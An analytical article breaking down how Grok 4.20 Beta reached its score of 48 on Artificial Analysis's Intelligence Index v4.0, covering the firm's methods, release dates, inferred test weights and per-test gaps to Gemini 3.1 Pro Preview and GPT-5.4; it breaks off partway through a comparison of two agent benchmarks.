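# How Grok 4.20 Beta scored on the Artificial Analysis benchmarks

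## What did Artificial Analysis test, and what did it report?

Grok 4.20 Beta is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI opened it to software developers on 10 March 2026. Artificial Analysis is a San Francisco firm that runs its own tests of AI models and publishes rankings. Within days of the release, it gave Grok 4.20 Beta a score of 48 on version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests. The Decoder reported in *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* that the two leading models scored 57 and that Grok 4.20 Beta scored six points higher than xAI's earlier Grok 4.

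| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index v4.0, March 2026 | Difference from Grok 4.20 Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57 | +9 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 57 | +9 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta (reasoning) | xAI | 48 | |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 42 | −6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 39 | −9 |

The 39 for Grok 4.1 Fast is Grok 4.20 Beta's score minus nine points. *Grok 4.20 Is Here*, a summary of Artificial Analysis's results on the blog gu-log, reported that nine-point gap. Grok 4.1 Fast is four months newer than Grok 4 but scored lower, so the size of xAI's improvement depends on which of the two Grok 4.20 Beta is compared with.

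Artificial Analysis announced the results in a thread on X, which Elizabeta Kuzevska, co-founder of the marketing firm Revenue Experts AI, quotes in part. Artificial Analysis named three improvements over Grok 4: the lowest rate of invented answers it had ever measured, first place on an instruction-following test, and high speed for a model of this ability.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed marking method, used to compare models. Models process and produce text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and developers pay by the million tokens. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. Developers use Grok through the API, while the public mostly uses it as a chatbot in an app.

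xAI's API is fairly young. The company opened a public beta of it in November 2024, and xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) date the arrival of Grok 4 to 9 July 2025 and of Grok 4.1 Fast to 19 November 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX has acquired xAI, and later sources use the merged name: Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the release of Grok 4.5 in July, is about "SpaceXAI". It is the same developer.

### Who Artificial Analysis is

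Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023. Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and repeatedly had to work out which model was good enough for each step. Almost nobody was comparing models independently, and nobody was weighing quality against speed and cost. They launched a website in January 2024 and employed just over 20 people by the time of their Latent Space podcast interview, *Artificial Analysis* (2026).

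Artificial Analysis decided early to run every test itself instead of collecting the figures that AI companies publish. Hill-Smith cites Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for which Google put 32 worked examples per subject into the prompt to get a score above GPT-4's on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A trick like that can change the ranking when models are a few points apart, so Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts.

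The public rankings are free to read, and the founders say that no company pays to appear in them. The firm makes its money from businesses that want to use AI and companies that build it. The first group subscribes to standardised reports, for instance on whether to lease chips or pay for a hosted service, and the second pays for private benchmarking of its own products. A highlights report from Artificial Analysis (2025) also advertises data files and access to the firm's database.

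Artificial Analysis sells services to the industry it ranks, which is a conflict of interest. The conflict is milder than that of a credit-rating agency whose published rating is paid for by the borrower, because the firm's paid work is separate from its public scores and its income from that work depends on people believing the scores. Outsiders largely have to take the founders' word for how well the two are kept separate.

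Artificial Analysis names eight investors on its website: Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo, Clem Delangue, Guillermo Rauch, Shawn Wang and Charlie Songhurst. Ng is the computer scientist behind the education company DeepLearning.AI, which disclosed his stake in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, its coverage of version 4.0 of the index. Wang, who goes by swyx, hosts the Latent Space interview, which is the fullest account of how the founders work. Its introduction calls the firm the "gold standard" of independent benchmarking, but that praise comes from an investor's own show.

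AI companies sometimes give Artificial Analysis a private endpoint, an address where the firm can reach a model that is not yet on sale. That model may differ from the one customers later get. To check, the founders say they follow a "mystery shopper policy". They register accounts that don't use the firm's domain, buy access, and repeat both the capability and speed tests. They tell the companies about this in advance. Hill-Smith says no company has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat either.

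The policy guards against a swapped model, but not against a developer who works towards the tests, which Hill-Smith called the biggest of the possible tricks. Once everyone watches a benchmark, researchers find ways to raise scores on it that may or may not help ordinary users. Hill-Smith cites competition mathematics, where models became exceptional without improving as much at everything else. The only remedy the founders offer is to keep building new tests.

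A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single run of a short multiple-choice test can be badly misleading. Artificial Analysis therefore repeats its tests until, Hill-Smith says, the index is accurate to within about one point either way at 95% confidence. He was speaking just before version 4.0 came out, so the figure applies to the previous version. If the accuracy was still similar in March, Grok 4.20 Beta's nine-point gap behind the leaders and six-point lead over Grok 4 are both far too large to be noise, though a one-point difference would mean little.

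### From the app to the API

The public got access to Grok 4.20 before developers did. *Technical Specifications of Grok-4.20*, a page by CometAPI, which resells access to models, dates the beta's first rollout to 17 February 2026. Subscribers could use it in the Grok app and on the web for about $30 a month, according to AI Scroll's *Grok 4.20 Launches with Multi-Agent Architecture, but Where's the Performance Leap?* At that time, xAI had published API prices only for the older Grok 4. An update called Beta 2 followed, and AIgazine lists its changes as better instruction following, fewer false claims by the model about its own abilities, and cleaner typesetting of formulas.

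These app versions had their own numbering and are easy to confuse with the model Artificial Analysis scored. Musk confused them, or at least blurred the distinction, when he replied to the firm's thread about the API model. He praised "Grok 4.20 Heavy (Beta 2)" as "extremely fast for deep analysis" and promised a Beta 3. Kuzevska then tried to check the firm's claims with 22 questions of her own, but she too used Heavy (Beta 2), so her results describe a different product from the one that scored 48.

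For the API release, sources give dates that lie more than a month apart. xAI's own entry is the one to trust: on 10 March 2026 it announced that "Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.20 Multi-agent are live". Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026), from another firm that tests models, has 9 March. That is presumably how one should read the version label 0309, month first and then day. The later dates mostly record when some other company began to offer the model:

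| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Release of the reasoning variant | Vals AI |
| 10 March | API release | xAI |
| 12 March | Release of the multi-agent beta, under its OpenRouter listing | Design for Online |
| 24 March | Release on Oracle's cloud | Oracle |
| 31 March | Release of the multi-agent variant, without the beta label | OpenRouter |
| 7 and 14 April | Release on Google's cloud, non-reasoning first | Google Cloud |

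OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can access models from many companies. Design for Online's *xAI* is a listing page that draws on OpenRouter. The two cloud dates come from Oracle's release note for its AI service (2026) and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*.

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2* covers a revised version of the model, which the firm dates to 7 April. Its April article on the next release, *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026), uses that revision for comparison, so the article's Grok 4.20 figures do not describe the March model. The API names are little help in telling the versions apart. They contained the word "beta" at launch, but by late June xAI's documentation had dropped it and kept "0309", according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026).

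### Which variant scored 48

xAI sold Grok 4.20 Beta in three forms. The reasoning variant writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps cost time and tokens, and they usually help on hard problems. The non-reasoning variant answers directly. The multi-agent variant sets several agents to work on one request at the same time: one may search the web while another analyses data, and the system combines their findings into a single reply. The developer sends one request and does not manage the agents. According to OpenRouter there are four of them at the low and medium effort settings and sixteen at the two higher ones.

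The score of 48 is for the reasoning variant, version 0309. Artificial Analysis measured its speed on xAI's own API, the service that paying developers used. LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)*, a listing page that republishes Artificial Analysis's data, gives the score as 48.5. Vals AI also tested this variant through xAI's API, on a different set of benchmarks, and by 13 March judged it generally better than xAI's previous models, with room for improvement in certain domains. Vals AI's overall accuracy figure for the model, 47.65%, is close to 48 only by coincidence, because the two firms average different tests.

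With reasoning off, the score falls to 29.7, according to LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Non-reasoning)*. This drop of almost 19 points is twice the gap between Grok 4.20 Beta and the leaders. The size of the drop varies widely by test. The model falls from 88.5% to 78.5% on graduate-level science questions, from 59.0% to 18.0% on reasoning over long documents, and from 82.9% to 47.8% on instruction following, where the reasoning variant took first place. Developers who chose the non-reasoning variant for its quick replies therefore got a much weaker model than the headline score suggested. It still scored above the median for non-reasoning models in its price tier, which Build Fast with AI gives as 21.

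Artificial Analysis does not seem to have scored the multi-agent variant. gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Beta*, a second summary of the March results, states that the firm had tested the other two variants "so far", and the firm's page for the April revision still has entries only for reasoning and non-reasoning. This may be because several tests in the index give the model tools, such as a command line, and OpenRouter notes that the multi-agent variant does not accept tools from the developer. To include the variant in a benchmark that compares single models, the firm would also have to decide how to treat a reply that sixteen agents contributed to.

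Design for Online still lists a score of 48.5 on the index for the multi-agent beta and attributes it to Artificial Analysis. Its page and LLMBase's entry for the reasoning variant have seven individual tests in common, and the results are identical to the decimal. Two systems that work so differently would not produce the same seven results, so a person or script has copied one system's results to the other.

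A separate entry, LLMBase's *xAI*, has a different mistake and almost certainly lists Grok 4's numbers under the multi-agent variant's name. It gives the variant an index score of 33.3, an instruction-following result of 53.7%, and a release date of 10 July 2025, which is eight months before the variant existed and one day after xAI released Grok 4. Artificial Analysis had reported that Grok 4.20 Beta scored 82.9% on the instruction-following test, 29.2 points better than Grok 4, which puts Grok 4 at the same 53.7%.

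## How is the score of 48 calculated?

The reasoning variant's 48 out of 100 is a weighted average of its results on ten tests. Artificial Analysis used version 4.0 of the index from January to June 2026. That version groups the tests into agents, coding, general, and scientific reasoning, and each category counts for 25%, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One test, AA-Omniscience, counts twice, once for the share of questions a model answers correctly and once for how rarely it gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. VentureBeat reported at the launch of version 4.0 that each part counts for 6.25%.

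The weights given here for the other nine tests are inferred. The best guide is version 4.1, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) published all the weights in June. In that version, Terminal-Bench, a command-line test, had twice the weight of the programming test SciCode, and Humanity's Last Exam had twice the weight of each of the other two science tests. If the same ratios held in version 4.0, they determine the weights in the coding and science categories. In the general category, AA-Omniscience leaves 12.5% for two other tests, or 6.25% each if they are weighted equally. The weights in the agents category are the least certain, but the most likely split is two to one in favour of GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

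### Agents and coding

GDPval-AA has an inferred weight of 16.7%. Its 220 tasks come from GDPval, a dataset that OpenAI built with professionals from 44 occupations. Those professionals had 14 years of experience on average, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a systems-analysis.ru wiki article on the test's second version. Each task calls for a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a report. The score of 48 uses the first version, which gave a model a command line, web access and at most 100 turns per task.

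There is no answer key for a slide deck, so Artificial Analysis has another AI model compare two models' work on the same task, with their names hidden, and declare a win, a loss or a tie. At the launch of version 4.0 the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview when Google retired the older model. Both judges were Google models, and Google's models also took the test. Artificial Analysis checked whether the judge favoured its own work, according to systems-analysis.ru. The rankings don't suggest a strong bias, since in mid-March Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared first place on the whole index but was only 19th on this test.

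τ²-Bench Telecom, with an inferred weight of 8.3%, puts the model on a phone company's support desk. It has 114 tasks. A second AI model, Qwen3 235B, plays a customer who has a problem with phone service, mobile data or picture messages. Both sides can take actions, so the model under test has to talk the customer through some of the steps as well as carry out its own. Only the outcome counts: if the customer's mobile data works at the end, the model passes, however clumsy the conversation was. Grok 4.20 Beta scored 96.5%, which left it almost nothing to gain here.

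The coding category has two tests. Terminal-Bench Hard (16.7%, inferred) consists of 44 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer. They include installing Windows XP, modernising an old COBOL program, recovering a password and training a small text classifier. The model must pass all of a task's automatic checks. Each attempt is limited to 100 rounds of planning and acting, two hours and a million input tokens. Artificial Analysis found that these limits mostly cut off models that were already repeating themselves without making progress.

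SciCode (8.3%, inferred) tests scientific programming. The model receives a research problem in steps, with background notes by scientists and the code for the earlier steps, and writes the next step in Python. A program runs the code and checks the output. Each step earns credit separately, so a model can score without solving a whole problem. Until September 2026, the program stopped after 60 seconds and counted unfinished code as wrong. Artificial Analysis then raised the limit to 300 seconds because some slow code was correct. Grok 4.20 Beta scored 44.7% before the change, so its result may be slightly too low, as may its rivals' results.

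### General ability and science

AA-LCR (6.25%, inferred) tests reasoning over long documents. Each of its 100 questions comes with about 100,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel, from sources such as company reports, government consultations and legal documents. An AI model (a version of Qwen3 235B in March) compares each answer with the official one.

When Artificial Analysis revised AA-LCR in September, it corrected 16 of the 100 official answers. If Grok 4.20 Beta had answered all 16 questions correctly and been marked wrong each time, the errors would have lowered its index score by one point at most. The real effect was surely smaller, and some of the corrections may have been too minor to change any marks.

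IFBench (6.25%, inferred) has 294 questions and tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as those about counting, formatting and rearranging sentences. A program can check the answers without judging their quality. It also accepts an answer that passes once its first or last line is removed, for example, so that a polite opening sentence doesn't cause a failure. Grok 4.20 Beta took first place on this test.

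AA-Omniscience consists of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The grader in version 4.0 was first Gemini 2.5 Flash and then Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Grok 4.20 Beta set its record on the non-hallucination rate component.

Humanity's Last Exam has the largest weight of the science tests, an inferred 12.5%. Artificial Analysis uses its 2,158 text-only questions, which cover mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The exam's makers chose questions partly by testing them on leading 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exam is biased against those models. In March, GPT-4o also graded the exam, comparing each answer with the reference answer and following the exam makers' marking instructions.

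GPQA Diamond (6.25%, inferred) has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen from a larger set because both expert checkers got them right and most non-experts got them wrong. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns about 25%.

CritPt (6.25%, inferred) is the hardest of the ten. More than 50 physicists wrote its problems, which are unpublished and resemble warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Artificial Analysis uses 70 problems; the 71 mentioned in press accounts of the launch include a worked example. The CritPt team's server marks each answer, which is a number, a formula or a short Python function. The best model in January, GPT-5.2, solved 11.5% of the problems, according to VentureBeat.

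### From an Elo rating to a percentage

Every test except GDPval-AA produces a percentage that can go straight into the average. GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating, as used in chess. Only the differences between these ratings are meaningful. In the standard formula, a model rated *d* points above its opponent should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. Models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model 276 points behind should win about 17% of the time, an example from the April article on Grok 4.3 by Artificial Analysis (2026).

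Artificial Analysis fixed the scale by setting GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1000. An archived copy of its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* from 18 March 2026 lists Grok 4.20 Beta at 1061, with a 95% interval from 1035 to 1089. By the standard formula, Grok 4.20 Beta should win about 59% of its comparisons with GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

The firm probably turns the rating into a percentage like this:

(Elo − 500) / 2000

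The percentage is (rating − 500) / 2000, so a rating of 500 or less counts as 0% and a rating of 2500 or more counts as 100%. Grok 4.20 Beta's rating of 1061 gives (1061 − 500) / 2000, or 28.05%.

This formula probably applied to the first version of GDPval-AA, but it is on record only for later tests. Artificial Analysis gives it for AA-Briefcase, which joined the index in September, and systems-analysis.ru gives it for the second version of GDPval-AA, which replaced the first in June. The March leaderboard contains a hint that the first version worked the same way. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and Molmo2-8B both have a rating of exactly 500 with no margin of error, although dozens of other models have measured ratings below that. Those two ratings look like placeholders for models that were never properly compared with others, and 500 would be the natural placeholder if it converts to zero.

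This conversion makes the index rather insensitive to GDPval-AA, despite the test's large weight of 16.7%. A model rated 120 Elo points above Grok 4.20 Beta would beat it in two out of three comparisons of their office work, but the higher rating would add only one point to its index score.

Elo ratings also change as Artificial Analysis adds models and comparisons. To keep the index stable, it freezes each model's rating when it adds that model. Grok 4.20 Beta's frozen rating may differ slightly from the 1061 on the leaderboard, but a difference of ten Elo points would change the index by less than a tenth of a point.

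### The sum

Seven of Grok 4.20 Beta's test results appear on LLMBase. The Elo rating comes from the March leaderboard, and the non-hallucination rate is the 78% that Artificial Analysis reported at the time. Multiplying each result by its weight gives the points that the test contributed to the index.

| Category | Component | Weight | Grok 4.20 Beta's result | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
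| Agents | GDPval-AA | 16.7% (inferred) | 28.1% (Elo 1061) | 4.7 |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | 8.3% (inferred) | 96.5% | 8.0 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | 16.7% (inferred) | 40.9% | 6.8 |
| Coding | SciCode | 8.3% (inferred) | 44.7% | 3.7 |
| General | AA-LCR | 6.25% (inferred) | 59.0% | 3.7 |
| General | IFBench | 6.25% (inferred) | 82.9% | 5.2 |
| General | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 6.25% | 78% | 4.9 |
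| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% (inferred) | 30.0% | 3.8 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 6.25% (inferred) | 88.5% | 5.5 |
| | **Subtotal** | **87.5%** | | **46.3** |
| General and science | AA-Omniscience accuracy and CritPt | 12.5% together | unknown | about 2.2 |
| | **Total** | **100%** | | **48.5** |

The 48.5 on LLMBase and the headline 48 are both right if the exact figure is just under 48.5.

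The listings omit AA-Omniscience accuracy and CritPt, which together must supply about 2.2 index points for the sum to reach 48. Each counts for 6.25% of the index, so their results must total about 35 percentage points. Most of that must be accuracy, since CritPt scores were so low at the time. If Grok 4.20 Beta solved between 0% and 12% of the CritPt problems, it answered somewhere between 23% and 35% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. The three most accurate models in January had scored 43% to 54%. A lower figure would fit a model that often declines to answer.

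This estimate is rough because every error in the rest of the table affects it. If the subtotal were wrong by half an index point, the estimate of 35 would be wrong by eight.

One way to check the inferred weights is against the separate coding score of 42.2 that LLMBase lists. Giving Terminal-Bench Hard twice the weight of SciCode produces the same score, (2 × 40.9 + 44.7) / 3 = 42.2. Equal weights would have produced 42.8, so the two-to-one split is almost certainly right.

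The evidence for the agents category is less direct. If its two tests had equal weights of 12.5%, Grok 4.20 Beta's excellent τ²-Bench result would count for more, and the nine known results would add up to 49.1, already above the published total. With the 20-to-14 ratio of version 4.1, the accuracy and CritPt scores could total only about 14 percentage points, so Grok 4.20 Beta's accuracy would be strikingly low for a model of its rank. A two-to-one split leaves a believable total for those two scores. This argument depends on the Elo formula, though, and a different formula with a different split could give the same overall score.

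Small weights also explain why a large change on a single test can move the index only a little. Grok 4.20 Beta lost nearly 19 index points with reasoning off, and its steep drops on IFBench and AA-LCR account for only 4.8 of them. Its Elo rating on GDPval-AA fell from 1061 to 936, which lowered the index by about one more point, and its ten-point drop on GPQA Diamond lowered it by 0.6. The remaining 12 or so points must have come from the other tests, mainly the heavily weighted ones.

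### Test conditions

The page where Artificial Analysis describes its general settings now covers version 5.0.1 of the index, but the settings in March were probably much the same. Models get instructions but no worked examples. The test suite in version 4.0 was in English and text-only, so Grok 4.20 Beta's ability to read images did not count toward its score.

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of each token is. Artificial Analysis sets it to 0 for models without reasoning, which makes their answers nearly repeatable, and to 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends something else. Models without reasoning can write at most 16,384 tokens per answer, while reasoning models can write as much as their developers allow, which varies by model. A customer who caps the length of a reasoning model's answers to save money may therefore get worse results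 than the index measures.

If a request fails for technical reasons, the firm retries it up to 30 times and then has a person look at the problem. It doesn't publish results that persistent failures have distorted. It doesn't retry a request because the answer was wrong. Most of the tests are scored by pass@1, which is the average success rate over single attempts. If the firm runs a test several times, it averages all the runs instead of picking the best one.

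Artificial Analysis runs each of the 44 Terminal-Bench Hard tasks three times, which makes 132 attempts, and Grok 4.20 Beta's 40.9% corresponds to 54 successes. τ²-Bench Telecom also gets three runs, and the model's 96.5% there corresponds to 330 successes in 342 attempts. IFBench and CritPt get five runs each. Repetition matters most for the short tests because each task has a larger effect on the index. Terminal-Bench Hard has a weight of 16.7%, so solving one more task on all three runs would have raised the index by almost 0.4 points, compared with less than 0.01 for one more correct answer on Humanity's Last Exam.

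### How precise is the 48?

Artificial Analysis estimates a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the index, according to VentureBeat. That presumably means one index point, in line with what Hill-Smith said about the previous version. The firm based this estimate on how much scores varied when it ran the tests more than ten times on certain models. If it tested Grok 4.20 Beta again in the same way, the new score would very likely be between 47 and 50. The interval could be somewhat wider for a model whose answers vary more than those of the models in the experiment.

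The interval covers only random variation between runs. It leaves out errors that stay the same in every run, such as a wrong answer key, a time limit that fails correct code, or a judge biased toward a certain style of slide.

It also doesn't account for chance in which questions the tests include. Terminal-Bench Hard has only 44 tasks, and Grok 4.20 Beta could have scored higher or lower on another 44 of the same kind and difficulty. In the extreme case, where the model either always or never solves a given task, the 95% interval for its 40.9% score would be about 14 percentage points either way, which would shift the index by more than two points. This affects comparisons between models less, because they are all tested on the same 44 tasks and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the others.

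The choice of tests affects the score more than either kind of luck. When Artificial Analysis replaced three of its tests in January, the top score fell from 73 to 50, although no model had become worse. Grok 4.20 Beta's score is especially sensitive to the choice of tests because its results are so uneven. In the agents category, it scored 96.5% on customer support and the equivalent of 28% on office work. If that category had used only the customer support test, with all other weights unchanged, Grok's overall score would have been about 60. With only the office work test, it would have been about 43. Its rivals' scores would also have changed, but by different amounts.

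## Which tests explain the nine-point gap to the leaders?

Grok 4.20 Beta trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview mainly on coding, office work and Humanity's Last Exam. Office work accounts for more than half of its gap to GPT-5.4. Grok beat both rivals at following instructions and at customer support, and it was much less likely to give a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one, but these strengths have little weight in the index.

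The nine-point gap is rounded. To one decimal place, Gemini scored 57.2, GPT-5.4 scored 56.8 and Grok scored 48.5, so Grok was 8.7 points behind Gemini and 8.3 behind GPT-5.4. Rounding also understated xAI's progress. Grok 4 scored 41.5, so the gain reported as six points was about seven.

The table gives each model's results under version 4.0 of the index. GPT-5.4 ran at "xhigh", its highest setting for reasoning effort.

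| Component | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 Beta | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 982 | 1062 | 1316 | 1674 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 74.9% | 96.5% | 95.6% | 87.1% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 37.9% | 40.9% | 53.8% | 57.6% |
| SciCode | 45.7% | 44.7% | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| AA-LCR | 68.0% | 59.0% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| IFBench | 53.7% | 82.9% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | unknown | 23–35% (estimate) | 55% | unknown |
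| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | unknown | 78% | about 50% | unknown |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.9% | 30.0% | 44.7% | 41.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 88.5% | 94.1% | 92.0% |
| CritPt | unknown | 0–12% (assumed) | 18% | unknown |
| **Intelligence Index v4.0** | **41.5** | **48.5** | **57.2** | **56.8** |

Most of the rivals' figures come from the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* and *GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* pages of AI Benchmark Model, a site that collects benchmark results. Design for Online lists the figures for Grok 4. The Elo ratings of Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 are from a late-April copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so they may differ slightly from the frozen ratings in the index. Grok 4.20 Beta's 1062 is the launch rating that gu-log reported, but the 18 March leaderboard shows 1061.

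Gemini's non-hallucination rate can be calculated from its accuracy and its combined score on AA-Omniscience. The combined score is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini scored 33, and Artificial Analysis put its accuracy at 55%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is about half of the 45% it failed to answer correctly, so its non-hallucination rate was about 50%.

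Gemini is the only one of the four models with a figure for every component, so it is a good check on the inferred weights. With its Elo rating converted to a percentage as Grok's was, its weighted total is 57.2, which matches the published score. Equal weights for the two agent tests would give 59.4, and the 20-to-14 ratio of version 4.1 would give 58.2. This makes the two-to-one split in favour of GDPval-AA, which was the least certain of the weights, much more likely to be right.

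The same weights turn each difference between the models into index points. A plus sign means that Grok 4.20 Beta was ahead.

| Component | Against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | −2.1 | −5.1 | +0.7 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | −2.2 | −2.8 | +0.5 |
| SciCode | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| AA-LCR | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
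| IFBench | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −1.8 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| AA-Omniscience and CritPt together | −0.6 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| **Total** | **−8.7** | **−8.3** | **+7.0** |

The row for AA-Omniscience and CritPt shows what is left of each total after subtracting the other eight tests, so it also includes any errors in the rows above it.

### The gap to Gemini

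Coding accounts for the largest part of the gap, about 3.3 index points. On Terminal-Bench Hard, Gemini succeeded in 71 of its 132 attempts and Grok in 54. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* describes SciCode as 288 programming steps from 80 laboratory problems. Gemini got about 170 steps right, 41 more than Grok. The Terminal-Bench gap is less certain because that test has so few tasks. But SciCode uses unrelated problems and has a similar gap, so Grok's weakness in coding is probably real. Matching Gemini in coding, with no other changes, would have raised Grok's index score to about 52.

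Grok lost another 2.1 points on office work and 1.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. The difference on the exam is more than 300 of its 2,158 questions, far too many to be due to chance. Grok also lost 0.9 points on reasoning over long documents.

GPQA Diamond has little effect on the gap because Grok and Gemini both scored close to the maximum. Grok still made almost twice as many mistakes, missing about 23 of the 198 questions to Gemini's 12.

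Grok and Gemini came out roughly level on AA-Omniscience as a whole. Grok declined to answer more often, and its record non-hallucination rate gained it about 1.75 points on Gemini. But its accuracy was probably between 23% and 35%, compared with Gemini's 55%, which lost it between 1.3 and 2.0 points. Grok probably lost between 0.4 and 1.1 points on CritPt.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when Google released Gemini in February, it led six of the ten tests: Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode, AA-Omniscience, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and CritPt. Those six make up 62.5% of the index, while IFBench, where Grok took first place, makes up 6.25%.

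### The gap to GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4's total was almost the same as Gemini's, but its strengths were quite different. Its rating for office work was 358 Elo points above Gemini's and 612 above Grok's. The difference from Grok contributes 5.1 points to the total index gap of 8.3. GPT-5.4 also did best of the four models on Terminal-Bench Hard, succeeding in 76 of 132 attempts, but it scored more than nine percentage points below Grok on τ²-Bench Telecom.

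Given the results of the other eight tests, Grok must have been 1.8 index points ahead of GPT-5.4 on AA-Omniscience and CritPt combined, most likely because it declined many questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong. GPT-5.4's combined score on AA-Omniscience was 10, according to *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. If GPT-5.4 solved about as many CritPt problems as Gemini, its AA-Omniscience accuracy would have been about 51% and its non-hallucination rate only about 15%. Grok would then have gained almost four index points from its lower hallucination rate and lost about two on accuracy and CritPt. This estimate is rough because it depends on a guess about CritPt and on all the other weights.

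DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranks first on three of the ten tests. The article calls the model GPT-5.4 Pro, but this appears to be a mistake, because the index and coding scores it gives match those of the standard model at xhigh. It also notes that GPT-5.4 ranks highest on benchmarks that OpenAI developed.

That remark matters because OpenAI created the tasks in GDPval-AA. A developer that chooses the tasks may also train its models for that kind of work, even without training on the tasks themselves. If GDPval-AA were removed and the other tests' weights scaled up to replace it, Grok's gap to GPT-5.4 would shrink to 3.8 points, but its gap to Gemini would still be 7.9.

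Still, models from other companies do well on this test. In late April, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rating of 1676, two points above GPT-5.4, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 had 1753. Any advantage OpenAI has from creating the tasks can't explain why Grok was also hundreds of points behind Claude.

### Where the gain over Grok 4 came from

About half of the seven-point gain over Grok 4 came from IFBench and τ²-Bench Telecom, two tests that Artificial Analysis later dropped from the index. Each added about 1.8 points.

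IFBench gives a model a task along with precise rules for the answer. It might ask for a short article in which every sentence has exactly ten words, or one that uses a certain word only in the second paragraph. The test has 58 kinds of rule, chosen to differ from those that models usually practise in training, so that a model has to understand a new rule instead of repeating a familiar pattern. Grok 4 passed 53.7% of the 294 questions and Grok 4.20 Beta passed 82.9%, or about 86 more questions. The 82.9% score was the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded at the time.

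IFBench has such a small weight that an 11-point rise on Terminal-Bench Hard would have raised the index as much as this 29.2-point rise did. IFBench also covers only part of what people usually mean by following instructions. For example, an article can pass if every sentence has the right number of words, even if it is dull or inaccurate. The result matters most to developers whose software needs answers in an exact format, because a misplaced heading or an extra field can make the next program fail.

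On τ²-Bench Telecom, failed attempts fell from 86 to 12 out of 342. AA-Omniscience and CritPt together added about two more points. Most of that gain probably came from fewer wrong answers, because Grok 4 already had the highest accuracy of any model when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November.

The remaining tests together added a little over one point. Grok 4.20 Beta did better than Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam and on office work, but its coding hardly improved. It succeeded in four more Terminal-Bench attempts, which could easily be chance, and did slightly worse on SciCode. The separate coding score rose from 40.5 to 42.2 in the eight months between the two releases, compared with 55.5 for Gemini.

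The score on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, fell from 68% to 59%. It fell even though xAI had just expanded the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 256,000 tokens to two million. A larger window lets a model accept longer texts but doesn't necessarily help it reason about them. The AA-LCR documents also fit into the old window, so the extra room didn't help on this test.

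### Why two agent tests disagree

Grok 4.20 Beta solved nearly every customer-support case in τ²-Bench Telecom, but its rating for office work was no better than that of Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper xAI model from November. Both benchmarks test agents, but they differ in almost every other way.

A case in τ²-Bench Telecom begins with a fault in a simulated customer's account or phone. For example, a customer abroad might have no mobile data because roaming is off. An AI model plays the customer and reports that the internet doesn't work, without being told the cause. Grok can look up the account and change settings on the phone company's side, but only the customer can check the phone and change its settings, so Grok has to ask the right questions to find the cause.

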